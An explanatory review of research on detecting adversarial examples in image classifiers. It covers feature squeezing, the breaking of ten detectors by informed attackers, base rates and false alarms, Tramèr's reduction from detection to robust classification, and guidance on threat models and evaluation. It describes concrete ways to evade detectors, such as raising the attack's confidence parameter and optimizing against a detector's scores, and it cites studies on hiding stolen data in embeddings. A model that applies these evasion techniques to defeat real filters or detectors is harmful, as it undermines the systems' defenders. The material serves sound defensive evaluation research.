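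Against eleven attacks that ignored the defense, the combined detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 4% and 5%. On CIFAR-10 it caught every image from the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack but only 21% of those from FGSM, a much cruder attack. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM's larger changes survived the squeezing. In a May 2017 note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, they had observed that squeezing was so effective against the Carlini–Wagner attack partly because the attack made small changes. They left attackers who adapt to the defense for later research, saying that adapting "appears to be non-trivial".

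He and colleagues carried out such an attack within weeks. Median smoothing gave them no trouble, because they could include it in the network as Carlini and Wagner had done with the blur. Rounding is harder to attack because it has no useful gradient. They ran the search without it, checked after each step whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier, and restarted from several random points. The mean L2 distortions were:

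| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Reduced color depth alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector took less distortion to fool than reduced color depth alone. Images that pass the combined detector get similar predictions before and after rounding, so nearly all of them should defeat color reduction too. The distortion of 0.945 reported for color reduction is therefore probably too high, which suggests that a search without a usable gradient can greatly overstate a defense's strength. He and colleagues call the distortion of 4.76 on MNIST very small, but people can begin to notice changes at 3.81.

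Xu and colleagues replied in the 2018 version of their paper by running He and colleagues' attack on their own MNIST network with a stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do and 24% when the target was the least likely label. When they limited the change to any pixel to 0.3, these rates fell to 1% and 0%. However, they appear to have clipped the attack's existing changes instead of searching for new ones within the limit. MNIST also suits the defense unusually well because most of its pixels are nearly black or white.

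They then randomly varied the brightness cutoff at which a pixel rounds to white, which lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once, much as Carlini and Wagner had optimized against many dropout networks, raised the rate to 46.5%, but many of the resulting digits were unrecognizable.

The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack can get past the detector without a special loss function if its confidence parameter κ is raised. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) showed this using the published networks and thresholds. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. At that setting, the untargeted attack never got past the MNIST detector, but at κ = 40 it succeeded 87% of the time, with a mean distortion of 3.59. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 32% at κ = 10 to 96% at κ = 50, with a distortion of 1.42.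 The high detection rates had therefore depended partly on the choice of κ.

### Combining weak defenses

Feature squeezing combines parts that its designers chose to complement each other. He and colleagues tested two other combinations.

Abbasi and Gagné proposed a defense that uses a general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. Disagreement among them lowers the system's confidence. Warren He and colleagues attacked it by minimizing the sum of the losses of all the networks that could recognize the target digit, and those networks unanimously classified every resulting image as that digit. They report that the attack needed 81% more distortion than one on a single classifier, but they compare a targeted attack with an untargeted one, which exaggerates the defense's effect.

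The other combination joined the density detector to those of Gong and colleagues and of Metzen and colleagues. To attack it, He and colleagues used the function G with the highest of the three detectors' scores. The mean distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible.

He and colleagues found that 43% of the images made to evade Gong and colleagues' detector also evaded Metzen and colleagues', and that 51% did so in the reverse direction. More than 90% of each set evaded the density detector, but this is weak evidence of transfer because that detector works poorly on CIFAR-10. The combination left out dropout, the strongest of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show how much dropout would have added.

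*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three defenses are too few to cover every kind of attack, and that a large and varied collection can do better. It trains many classifiers, each on a differently transformed copy of the data, and combines their predictions. But Abbasi and Gagné's defense already had 21 networks, and He and colleagues fooled it by adding up the networks' losses. This method works for any number of networks with usable gradients, although a larger collection gives an attacker more networks to fool and more gradients to compute.

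## Why detecting adversarial examples looked easy

The table below gives Carlini and Wagner's results for the ten detectors. Both attackers used the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the unaware attacker ignored the detector, while the informed one knew all its parameters. Arrows show how the mean L2 distortion rose from an undefended network to a defended one.

| Detector | Signal | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
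|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues: extra class | Classifier output trained on adversarial images | MNIST: 98.5% flagged. CIFAR-10: too many false alarms | Always succeeds. MNIST: 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues: separate network | Pixels | MNIST: 98% accuracy. CIFAR-10: too many false alarms | Always succeeds. MNIST: 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues: inner-layer network | Values in an inner layer | CIFAR-10: 81% flagged, 28% false alarms | Succeeds. CIFAR-10: 0.169 → 0.227 |
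| Hendrycks and Gimpel: late components | Late PCA components of the image | Works on MNIST. CIFAR-10: no visible difference | Succeeds by changing only early components |
| Bhagoji and colleagues: fewer components | None; the classifier sees only early components | No separate test | Succeeds more easily than on an ordinary convolutional network |
| Li and Li: cascade | Statistics of the inner layers | First stage: 62% flagged, 37% false alarms on MNIST; 56% and 40% on CIFAR-10 | No test reported |
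| Grosse and colleagues: batch test | Difference between two sets of images | No difference found with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | No test reported |
| Feinman and colleagues: density | Distance from training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST. CIFAR-10: 80% of adversarial images score as more natural than the originals | Succeeds. MNIST: 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Feinman and colleagues: dropout | Disagreement between random networks | 75% flagged on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time. MNIST: 2.05 → 3.68. CIFAR-10: about five times the baseline |
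| Li and Li: blurring | None; the classifier sees a blurred image | Corrects 80% of low-confidence images | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Most of these detectors had done well in their designers' own tests. Several reasons likely explain this, and each fits some rows of the table better than others.

### Weak attacks, familiar attacks and easy datasets

FGSM and JSMA change an image far more than necessary, and large changes are easy to detect. Grosse and colleagues found that the more an attack changed the images, the more reliably their batch test detected it. On MNIST, the five attacks that Feinman and colleagues used changed the digits by between 2.62 and 6.22 on average, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed only 2.05. Against that attack, the batch test detected nothing, and the inner-layer network's detection rate fell from 99% to 81%. Carlini and Wagner judge six of the ten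 defenses significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who doesn't know a defense is in place.

But larger changes are not always easier to detect. On MNIST, Feinman and colleagues' combined detector, which uses both density and dropout, had an AUC of 97.2% for repeated FGSM that stopped as soon as the label changed. The AUC fell to 82.1% when the attack continued and changed the digits about twice as much. The randomized networks that dropout produces disagree on images just past the decision boundary, so even a careful attack can be detectable. Weak attacks also can't explain why some detectors, such as dropout on both datasets, recognized the strong attack when it wasn't designed to evade them.

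Detection may also have looked easy because the detectors were tested on familiar attacks. Four of the ten learn from adversarial images and may recognize only the attacks in their training set. Feinman and colleagues made this objection to the inner-layer network, noting that nobody knew how many of the possible attacks its training images covered. Their own combined detector had a milder form of the problem. Neither of its two scores depends on a particular attack, but they trained the rule for combining the scores on images from the same attacks they used in the test. They did add random noise to some images and count these as natural, so the detector couldn't succeed by flagging every disturbed image.

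The trained detectors may have looked more general than they were because they were tested on familiar attacks. But unfamiliar attacks don't explain their failures in the table, because Carlini and Wagner trained all four on images from the attack used in the test, and all four still did badly on CIFAR-10.

The choice of dataset explains more. On MNIST, the extra class, the separate network, the late principal components and the density detector all recognized the attack made without knowledge of them, but on CIFAR-10 they failed. The late components worked on MNIST because of the blank border around each digit. Grosse and colleagues had noticed that MNIST's border pixels are barely used, and suggested this as one reason why their extra class worked better on digits than on Android apps. But a small, simple dataset can't explain why the inner-layer network had looked good on CIFAR-10 and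 part of ImageNet, or why dropout detected more adversarial images on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

### Informed attackers with weak methods

All the detectors that did well against an attacker unaware of them failed against one who knew about them. The attacker's knowledge explains more of the results than anything else does, and the designers may have forgotten about informed attackers.

Hendrycks and Gimpel, Metzen and colleagues, and Bhagoji and colleagues all attacked their own defenses with full knowledge of them. Grosse and colleagues wrote that a defender must consider the strongest attacker and gave the attacker complete access to the network, but the attacker then used FGSM or JSMA. A common mistake was therefore to give the attacker plenty of knowledge but a poor method for using it. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack but didn't aim it at their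 detector's scores. Even Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed because they chose the wrong loss function, which made the detector look stronger than it was.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Metzen and colleagues measured accuracy on a set of images that was half natural and half adversarial. In most real systems, nearly all inputs would be natural, so false alarms would matter much more.

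Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector catches every attack but flags 1% of natural inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags the one adversarial input and about 100 of the 9,999 natural ones, so only one alarm in 101 is real. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are adversarial,

share of alarms that are real = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false positive rate would have to be 0.01%.

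A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to measure. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets have 10,000 images each, so a detector with that rate would flag about one natural image in either set, and could easily flag none or three by chance.

The AUC also hides the problem because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones no defender would use. If the scores of natural and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, Feinman and colleagues' detector, with AUCs of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, would catch about 39% and 20% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. The real curves may have other shapes, but a detector with an AUC around 90% can still miss most attacks at any practical threshold.

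Grosse et al. and Gong et al. both reported how their detectors performed on natural images, so unreported false positives don't explain all the early optimism. The attacker also controls the base rate of adversarial images. Submitting thousands of them makes a larger share of the alarms real, although the number of false alarms stays the same.

### Whether adversarial examples must differ from natural images

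Several of the detectors were based on the belief that adversarial examples differ in kind from natural images. Grosse and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples "have to inherently be distributed differently" from the training data. Feinman and colleagues assumed that these examples don't lie on the manifold, the thin surface that contains natural images.

It is easy to confuse two claims here:

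- The adversarial images made by certain attacks differ from natural images by some measure.
- Every image that fools the classifier and stays close to a natural image must differ by that measure.

The experiments showed that adversarial examples from the attacks tested usually differed from normal images, but a detector that resists informed attackers needs this to be true of every adversarial example they could find. For example, Feinman and colleagues found that 92.4% of images from one attack on CIFAR-10 had a lower density than the originals. This is good evidence about that attack, but an informed attacker can look for images like the remaining 7.6%. Most of Carlini and Wagner's closest adversarial examples had a higher density than the originals, which disproved the claim that adversarial examples always have a lower density.

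Grosse and colleagues' theoretical argument for a difference in distribution doesn't establish the second claim either, because the difference may vary from one attack to the next. The defender has to choose a test first, and an informed attacker can then choose an attack that passes it.

The argument is also about distributions, and a difference between them may reveal little about a single image. Suppose a score averages 0 for natural images and 0.1 for adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. With about 2,000 images of each kind, a standard statistical test would usually find the difference. But a detector using this score to pick the adversarial image from a pair, one natural and one adversarial, would be right only 53% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network also mislabeled 8.5% of ordinary test images, so a wrong label isn't a sign that an image is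 unnatural.

Feinman and colleagues assumed that any change that preserves an image's meaning would push it off the manifold of natural images, but some such changes keep it on the manifold. For example, slightly brightening a photograph of a cat produces another natural photograph of a cat.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that there are "no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial examples from regular images. Undiscovered ones could still exist, since breaking ten detectors couldn't rule them out.

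### Useful patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave a reason why adversarial changes might look natural to a detector. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. The feature is useful but not robust, because after the attack it points to the wrong class on average.

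Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including patterns too faint for people to see. On this account, an adversarial change replaces one class's faint patterns with another's. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as cat.
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier labels it a cat.
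3. Give the image the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the old label determined the new one, so all dogs might be relabeled as cats. Any visible features the classifier learned would then lead it to the wrong answer on ordinary images, but it still got 43.7% right. The adversarial changes were therefore not meaningless noise, since they taught the classifier to recognize real cats.

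Ilyas and colleagues did not study detectors, but their result weakens the idea that an adversarial image must contain something foreign. The faint patterns that make a classifier label a dog as a cat may also occur in natural images of cats. The altered image is still unusual because it combines a dog's visible features with a cat's faint ones. A detector could look for that mismatch, but it would need to recognize the dog reliably while an attacker was trying to prevent it.

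Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues say their findings don't rule out other causes, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features. A new classifier can't learn to recognize natural images from those examples.

### How a robust detector becomes a robust classifier

Adversarial examples share one property by definition: the classifier mislabels them. Checking for this directly requires knowing the correct label. Tramèr (2021) formalized the connection between detection and classification in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

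Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε around a natural image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. A classifier that cannot reject images is robust at a given distance if it correctly labels every image within that distance.

Given a system that is robust at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For an input x̂, which may be adversarial, the classifier works as follows:

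1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved a natural image x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The system accepts x, and x lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the search has at least one image to find. If it finds a different image, x′, that image is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. The system is robust at that distance and has accepted x′, so its label for x′ must be correct.

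Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, only 000 and 111 are valid. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because three errors are needed to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message.

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. The proof uses a point halfway between the natural image and the altered one, and such a point exists for distances such as L2 and L-infinity. The detector may also reject natural images near a class boundary, so it can be less accurate on natural images than the original classifier.

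The classifier in the first proof is impractical because of the search in step 2. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and trying every combination of just two settings per value would take about 10⁹²⁵ runs. Gradient descent might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to, and an attacker could look for inputs on which it fails.

However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and does all the extra computation when it receives an image. Tramèr thinks this matters because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Networks trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do much worse on new ones. If computing power is not the obstacle, even an impractical classifier that was far more robust would be a surprising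 discovery.

### Checking published claims

The reduction gives a way to judge a detector's reported results before anyone attacks it. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and compared each one's results at distance ε with those of a leading robust classifier at ε/2. When a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the detector's total robust error by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This can count some images twice and so overstate the error, which means that a detector's implied claim may be even stronger than the estimate. The comparison included three of the teams behind the ten detectors, as well as feature squeezing:

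| Detector | Dataset and distance ε | Implied robust accuracy | Robust classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than the best at the time, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. One later detector was tested against an informed attacker. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabeled 5% of natural images, and the detector missed 19% of attacks and flagged 20% of natural images. Those rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half that distance, so he concluded that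 the attack in the test was probably too weak.

Most of the 14 papers reported results against a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. A paper that claims only to detect FGSM images doesn't make the claim he finds implausible. His comparison is therefore a strong argument against calling a detector secure, but it doesn't show that the reported detection rates are false.

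Certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, can test the theory. One certified classifier kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each value could change by up to 4/255. The converse proof implies that an impractical detector could achieve the same accuracy at 8/255, and a practical certified detector reached 37% at that distance. Detection was easier, but only in that it tolerated changes about twice as large, which is the advantage the theorem allows.

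### What the reduction leaves open

Tramèr didn't prove that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognize slightly altered images, so robust classification is presumably possible, and robust detection would be too. A task might also have a practical robust detector but no practical robust classifier, because the reduction ignores running time. The reduction also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality (the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour). The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts neighboring altered pixels, doesn't obey it.

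Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) account for computing power in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* In their model, the defender publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, but can keep secret some information that the rule uses. The defender succeeds if it labels an attacker's batch of inputs mostly correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from inputs in a natural batch. They prove that every learnable classification task has either such a defense or a single attack that fools every defender. In both cases, the winning side needs roughly the square of the losing side's computing resources.

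The theorem doesn't settle which of the two holds for photographs. Its standard for detection is also looser than Tramèr's, because a difference in flag rates across a batch may not show which images are adversarial. But Gluch and colleagues show that a theory of detection can include limits on computing power.

### Detection research in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers test detectors against attackers who know about them. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on images made with PGD and tests it on four other attacks without retraining. It separately tests an attack that takes the detector into account.

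*USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both the classifier and a detector that examines batches of images. The attacker uses PGD to maximize

(sum of the classifier's losses over the batch) − (the detector's statistic)

This is the right kind of test, but the printed formula has no weight to balance its two parts. If the sum of the losses is much larger than the statistic, the search may mostly optimize for fooling the classifier and do little to evade the detector.

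*KoALA* (2025) flags an image when two ways of classifying it disagree, and proves that its detector is correct under stated conditions. The proof also covers informed attackers, but only when their attacks meet those conditions. *Shapes are not enough* tests its detector on attacks generated in other training runs, so the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector being tested. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed, and recommends attacking each detector directly.

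*VectorSmuggle* (2026) shows the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of attacker. It studies people who hide stolen data in embeddings, the lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent documents. One of its detectors recognized random noise of a certain size perfectly (AUC 100%). When an attacker optimized changes of the same size against that detector, its AUC fell to zero, meaning it rated every altered embedding as more normal than the unaltered ones. The changes barely affected the embeddings' direction, the study's measure of how well they still work.

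### Detectors for unaware and limited attackers

A detector can be worth having even if an expert could defeat it. Metzen and colleagues point out that many systems have to show users the classifier's answers but can keep the detector's output private, so assuming an attacker has access to the detector is a stronger assumption than assuming access to the classifier. Grosse and colleagues compare their batch test to an intrusion detection system, which can warn that an attack is under way without identifying every malicious input. In particle physics, the detector in *Shapes are not enough* reduced the share of attacks that fooled the classifier to between 5% and 8%, a lower share than training on adversarial examples achieved.

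Attackers can learn about a detector without seeing its parameters, which weakens the case for relying on secrecy. In the limited-knowledge test of Metzen and colleagues' detector, most images that evaded the attacker's own copy also evaded the original. *VectorSmuggle* notes that an attacker who doesn't know the design may be able to train a substitute from the system's responses. Secrecy therefore protects a detector best when attackers have few chances to test it and little reason to try. *VectorSmuggle* recommends treating its simple detectors as a deterrent to casual attackers and relying on cryptography for security.

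## What the breaks taught about threat models

Whether a detector is worth having, or any other defense works, depends on who might attack it. JSMA almost always failed on distilled MNIST networks, but Carlini and Wagner's modified version almost always succeeded with the same limit of 112 changed pixels. Distillation therefore stops the original JSMA, but not every attacker who can change 112 pixels. A claim about security has to cover all such attackers, because they can choose their method.

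A threat model defines a designer's claim by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because a scientific claim must be one that an experiment could contradict. "This network is robust" is too vague to test. If the attacker has no limits, the claim is trivially false, since the attacker could replace the picture or alter the network's weights. If there are limits but the designer has not stated them, he can dismiss any successful attack as out of bounds. An experiment could, for example, refute the claim that changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.5 will fool the network on at most 10% of test images.

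A threat model also needs to state the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes integrity attacks, which get something harmful past a filter, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the filter becomes unusable. In one availability attack it describes, a spam filter was sent emails full of ordinary words and, after training on them, blocked legitimate mail. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors all tried to get altered images accepted, so they didn't test whether an attacker could make a detector reject natural ones.

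### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have long held that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs's principle allows only secrets that are small and that the defender can change, such as a key. A defender can replace a leaked key, but if security depends on a secret design, a leak means building a new system. Carlini and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning with two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to learn anything about the secret by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input, as in the dropout detector, meet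 both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker who can work out the expected output can subtract it from the observed one and recover the vector.

A network's trained parameters make a poor secret key by this standard. Retraining changes them, but networks trained on similar data often share adversarial examples, so images made to fool the old network may also fool the new one. An attacker can also learn a usable approximation of a classifier from its outputs, as the substitute attack on distillation showed.

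Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it wasn't clear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of distillation. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), Papernot examined threat models for machine learning using Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for secure computer systems. One of these is open design, which means not relying on the secrecy of the mechanism.

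### Warnings from spam and malware filters

Security researchers had raised these issues a decade before the breaks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems and discussed possible defenses in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). In *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010), they reserved the term "secure learning" for algorithms that perform well under adversarial conditions, and asked how to check whether an algorithm qualifies.

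Huang and colleagues describe a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker, who may know that choice, then decides how to manipulate the data. Many tests of the 2015–2017 defenses reversed this order. FGSM dates from 2014 and JSMA from 2015, so a designer who tested a new defense against the unmodified attacks let the defender move second.

Biggio and Roli use spam to illustrate what happens when each side only reacts to the other. In 2005, spammers began hiding their text inside images. Designers built filters that could read text in images, so spammers covered the text with random noise. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers instead attack their own system before releasing it, fix the weaknesses they find and repeat.

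Biggio and Roli also describe an earlier case that closely resembles distillation. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. It fooled a nonlinear classifier on only 0.025% of the files. They had no rigorous explanation, but they suspected that the classifier transformed its inputs in a way that was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli point out that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Biggio's group wrote an attack that followed the nonlinear classifier's gradient, so it didn't need to invert the transformation. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

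### What each test can show

The three attackers that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 support different conclusions:

| Attacker | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The defense fails against anyone who has the classifier | An attacker who takes the defense into account may still succeed |
| Limited knowledge | Hiding the parameters doesn't save the defense | Hiding them may help, or the attacker may have used too small a margin |
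| Perfect knowledge | The defense fails once its parameters are known, but may still hinder other attackers | The defense may be secure, if the attack was a good one |

If an attacker who doesn't know about a defense can beat it, the defense is broken, but that attacker's failure is almost no evidence that the defense is secure. Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST, it caught nearly all the Carlini–Wagner images at first, but none once the attack took the extra class into account.

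Some researchers apparently drew the wrong conclusion from the zero-knowledge test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues explained that the test was meant only to show that some defenses failed even against a very weak attacker. They wrote that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making this explicit, and asked researchers to stop citing the 2017 study as support for testing only against unaware attackers. They see "no justification" for studying such an attacker at all. This goes too far, since a company may want to know how well a detector stops careless attackers, even though stopping them doesn't show that the detector is secure.

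Random testing is a poor substitute for an attack because an attacker searches for failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a search that follows the gradient might find one in minutes.

Defenders usually want to know how many images an attacker can alter successfully within a given distortion limit, and the mean distortions reported in the 2017 study don't show this. Suppose that fooling one network takes a distortion of 2 on every image, while fooling another takes 0.5 on half of the images and 3.5 on the rest. Both networks have a mean of 2, but an attacker limited to a distortion of 1 fools the first network on no images and the second on half of them.

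Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the maximum size of the change an attacker may make. They also recommend attacks that make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label within that limit, instead of stopping at the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner's method can produce the same kind of curve, because it gives the size of a successful change for every image.

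### The recommendations of 2017

Carlini and Wagner ended their study of the ten detectors with five recommendations:

1. Test the defense with a strong iterative attack, and use FGSM and JSMA only as a preliminary check.
2. Show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails. For a detector, this means writing a function that is lowest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, and running a strong attack on it.
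3. Report both true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.
4. Test on more than MNIST.
5. Release the source code.

Carlini and Wagner admit that much of their advice may seem obvious, but add that most of the papers they examined followed none of it. That is too harsh, since three of the seven teams had attacked their own defenses with full knowledge of how they worked, and at least two others had tested on CIFAR-10 as well as MNIST.

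The third recommendation matters because very different detectors can have the same accuracy. In a test with equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and raises no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that catches every attack but flags 80% of natural images also has an accuracy of 60%. The first could be useful as one of several safeguards, while the second would make most systems unusable.

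Carlini and Wagner based the fourth recommendation on the results of applying MNIST defenses to CIFAR-10. Some could no longer classify ordinary images accurately. Others failed to detect even FGSM images, and the rest were weaker under attack than defenses originally tested on CIFAR-10.

Without public code, testers have to rebuild a defense themselves, as Carlini and Wagner did for seven of the ten detectors. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reviewed another group of defenses in 2018, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them, according to the 2019 guidance.

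Releasing code doesn't guarantee that anyone can run it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected defenses to test whether AI agents can break them. Of the 211 papers they found that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code, they could reproduce only 46. They usually gave up on the others after a few hours, often because the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions, and they stress that failing to reproduce a paper doesn't make it wrong.

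The 2019 guidance turned the five recommendations into a much longer checklist. One addition is that designers who test a network against several attacks should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool the network on a different 50 of 100 images, its accuracy is 50% against each attack, but a real attacker can try both on every image and would fool it on all 100.

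Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist mechanically. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy them all.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

A designer who claims that a defense is secure within certain limits is claiming that no attack within those limits will work, so one successful attack refutes the claim. A failed attack shows at most that this particular attack doesn't work, and it may not show even that, because the attacker may have made a mistake. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the dropout detector mostly failed, but their second, which used a different loss function, almost always succeeded. If they had stopped after the first, they would have reported that the defense usually worked against an attacker who knew all its parameters.

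Carlini and colleagues found that attacking a defense with the most obvious loss function often makes the defense look much stronger than it is. Designers can easily miss this because, after months of work on a defense, a failed attack looks like success. The researchers urge designers at that point to try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong.

*AutoAdvExBench* contains an extreme example of failed attacks that reveal nothing about a defense's strength. In its first version, no AI agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks. The agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors, so they never tested the defenses properly.

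There are often signs that an attack is faulty. According to the 2019 guidance, it may fail even with unlimited distortion, do worse than an attack that doesn't use the gradient, do no better with many small steps than with one large one, or do no better than random noise. But a weak attack may show none of these signs, so their absence doesn't mean that a defense is secure.

A mathematical proof avoids the problem because it covers every attack within its limits. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but in 2019 the best defenses without proofs appeared far more robust. The proofs also applied only to particular images, so a proof that no small change alters the label of any of 1,000 test images doesn't cover the next image the network receives.

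Attackers must also stay within the stated threat model if they want to refute a defense's claim. If a designer claims security only against changes with an L2 size below 1.5, a change that exceeds that limit doesn't refute the claim, even if it is small in L-infinity. It may still show that the defense has little practical use. Carlini and Wagner evaded the density detector on MNIST with changes that people could begin to notice. Whether that counts as a break depends on how much distortion the defender meant to protect against.

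### Objections to the informed attacker

Few real attackers know every parameter of the system they attack. Apruzzese and colleagues made this point in a paper's title, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Ares* (2022), which presents a tool for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, attributes the lack of interest in adversarial examples among people who build machine-learning systems partly to unconvincing threat models. It cites a survey in which most organizations had heard of adversarial examples, but respondents remarked that the subject "looks futuristic".

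Testing against a perfect-knowledge attacker is useful even if such attackers are rare. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for testing robustness. The first is to defend against real attackers. The second is to find out how badly a system could fail by accident, since a system that a perfect-knowledge attacker can't break is unlikely to fail by chance. The third is to compare machines with people, who are rarely fooled by small changes to an image.

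The experiments also suggest that an attacker's ignorance of the defense protects a system less than it seems to. In the limited-knowledge test of Grosse and colleagues' defense, hiding the classifier made the attack much harder, but the defense itself added almost no protection. A defender who cites the attacker's ignorance should therefore check how well the system would do without the defense.

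A different objection to limits on distortion is that someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter doesn't need it to be almost identical to some original. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) criticized the field for relying on such limits. Carlini and colleagues cite that paper and agree that this kind of limit is "highly limited" as a description of real threats. For example, an attacker can change a malicious program as much as he likes, provided it still does its job.

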